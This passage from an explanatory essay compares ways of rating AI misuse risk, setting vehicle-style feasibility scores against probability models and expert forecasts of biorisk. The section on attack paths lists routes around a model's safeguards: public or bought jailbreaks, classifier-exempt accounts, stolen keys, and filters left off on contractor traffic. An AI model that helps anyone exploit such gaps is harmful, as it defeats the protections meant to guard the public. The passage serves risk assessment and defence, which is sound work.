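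Anthropic calls these the marginal and the absolute risk. Its policy requires a Risk Report to cover the absolute risk that remains after protective measures. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead on the grounds that its own share is small, it must also compare its models with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision.

The company can protect itself whatever the AI developers do. If the clerk always phones the supplier on a number already on file before changing the account details, better-written messages help the fraudster much less.

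### Cheap attacks in large numbers

The score doesn't capture any help AI gives with a cruder fraud, such as messaging a stranger while pretending to be a relative who needs money. A beginner with a phone can do this in less than a day without any private information, so it scores 0 without AI. Since the score can't go any lower, the uplift is 0.

But AI can still multiply the number of victims, even if it makes each attempt less likely to succeed. A gang of ten people who each hold 20 conversations a day, with one conversation in 200 leading to a payment, would find one victim a day. If they let a model that is only half as persuasive hold 10,000 conversations a day, they would find 25.

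Anthropic's investigators include scale in their definition of uplift for this kind of reason, and the jailbreak scale includes a question about breadth. A partial remedy is to score the repetition of an attack separately, as the smart-card rules do. For fraud, raters would record the labour needed per victim.

### Estimating the probability after all

Some researchers think that assessors should estimate how often misuse will happen. The non-profit SaferAI does so for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). It built nine models of different kinds of attack, each divided into steps. For each one it estimated how AI changes four quantities, whose product is the expected harm:

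Harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Human experts and language models acting as experts estimated each quantity from an AI model's scores on standard hacking tests. The human experts revised their answers over several rounds. SaferAI then combined the estimates in a simulation that drew random values from each quantity's range thousands of times. It found that AI makes attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, though how it does so varies by type of attack.

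This method captures the gang's 25-fold increase, which the feasibility score could not. It also shows how modest changes compound. If AI raises each of the four quantities by half, the harm grows about fivefold. Errors compound too. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 9. If all four are wrong by a factor of 3 in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 81. Experts who share an exaggerated or complacent view of AI would err in the same direction, and several copies of one language model might too.

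*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters with good track records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

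On these figures, the added risk is at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (1.2 percent of 100,000), and the protective measures would prevent at least 1,100 of them. A government could compare that reduction with the cost of the measures, which no feasibility rating would allow it to do.

The figures warrant caution. Most of the experts thought that AI would not reach that level on the test before 2030, but results from the testing group SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in the spring of 2025. Experts who misjudged the technology by five years may also have misjudged its consequences. No one can check a yearly chance of 0.3 percent against events within a lifetime, either.

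Anthropic cites an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI that turns capability tests into risk estimates. Anthropic concludes, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI could materially increase the likelihood of chemical and biological attacks, and it acts on that conclusion without adopting a numerical estimate.

### No complete list of attack paths

An AI developer can list the ways of getting dangerous help out of its model, much as engineers can list every port and radio in a car. Anthropic's February report lists eight for chemical and biological weapons, one of them redacted. They include using a public jailbreak, buying a secret one, abusing an account that is exempt from the classifiers, and stealing the model.

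Even that list can fail in practice. Anthropic wrote in February that it expected periods without working classifiers to be rare. In August it disclosed that the classifiers had not been running on some traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* identifies the traffic as contractors' conversations. Whoever used those accounts did not need a jailbreak, so it did not matter how hard one was to find, though this does not mean that anyone misused the accounts. A tested safeguard therefore deserves credit only for the traffic it covers.

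Attackers can also use stolen access to an account. According to Anthropic's investigators, one criminal group spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an AI access key stolen from a company. A developer that rates its safeguards for anonymous customers also has to consider what a thief could do with a trusted customer's key.

No AI developer can make a comparable list of the harmful things people might do with a model's help. Google DeepMind's seven attack chains cover familiar cyberattacks and would not include a new kind of fraud or sabotage. Because each feasibility score applies to only one attack path, a developer can score the paths it knows about but can't conclude from low scores that the whole model is safe.

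### Many people gain the ability at once

A feasibility rating describes one attacker, but when a model lowers the expertise an attack requires, far more people may be able to carry it out. Suppose 10,000 experts in the world can carry out a certain attack, and one person in 10 million would try it if able. The expected number of attackers is 0.001. If a model lets 100 million ordinary users carry it out, the expected number rises to 10.

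In Annex G, lowering the required expertise from expert to layman is worth 6 points. The same 6 points would apply if the attack also required a rare machine that only 50 people could use, but then the model would add hardly any attackers. Because the same change in points can add very different numbers of attackers, an assessor needs to know how many people fell just short of the old requirement.

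A jailbreak also works for everyone who learns of it, and a rating made for a single user doesn't show that a thousand others can copy it the same day.

### Weights cannot be recalled

Anthropic briefly suspended Claude Fable 5 because of export controls and then restored it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot suspend copies that others have already downloaded.

The date of the rating therefore matters more for open weights. A developer can rate a hosted model with its present safeguards and revise the rating when someone defeats them. For open weights, it would be safer to follow the FDA's approach to a device's whole life by not counting safeguards that users can remove and by assuming that attackers will have better tools in later years.

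Time can also help defenders. They patched Log4Shell and updated their scanners to detect it, so the ability to find it no longer makes a model dangerous. An uplift that matters on the day of release can disappear if defenders use the same model first. This is more likely for software flaws than for biological weapons, since, as Anthropic notes, robust defences against such weapons are hard to build.

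### Extreme harm at very low feasibility

Under the vehicle standard's example matrix, many companies would accept the risk of any attack with very low feasibility, even one with the highest impact rating. That rating covers fatal injuries, whether one person dies or many. This is tolerable for cars, because most attacks on them threaten a limited number of people.

An attack with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people would kill 1,000 people a year on average. One with a 1 in 10 chance of killing 100 people would kill 10 a year. The matrix would probably give the second attack the higher value, which is not tolerable when the first is a pandemic.

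Anthropic reasons this way about biological weapons, where it considers the expected harm substantial even if few people ever try. It treats new kinds of weapon as a priority even though the whole sequence of events leading to their use is "highly unlikely". A developer that copied the car industry's threshold for action would dismiss these cases.

### Practices worth borrowing

The thresholds, trials, jailbreak scale and probability models are published methods, but scoring uplift in attack-potential points is inferred from the comparison with cars and pumps and would need testing before anyone relied on it. The obvious test is to have two teams score the same misuse separately, since analysts already disagree about the window of opportunity for a car, a much simpler product.

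Some of the ratings' reporting practices would be useful even without the points. In the spirit of Breier and Hou's rules, an AI developer could report who took part in an uplift trial, which tools the control group had, which of the five kinds of effort the model reduced, and which traffic the safeguards were running on. The "2.53 times" figure would then be easier to interpret, and a later assessor could tell which part had gone out of date.

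For catastrophic harms, a developer could use the kind of threshold that worked for the login on the example pump. Take a safeguard that would halve the chance of an attack that kills a million people, and suppose that it costs the equivalent of ten lives a year because it also blocks some useful medical research. It is worth having if the yearly chance of the attack is more than

10 / (0.5 × 1,000,000) = 1 in 50,000

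Nobody knows the true chance. But experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of an epidemic a tenth that size at 1 in 330 even before the AI advance they were asked about, so a safeguard like this might be justified even if their estimate is 100 times too high.
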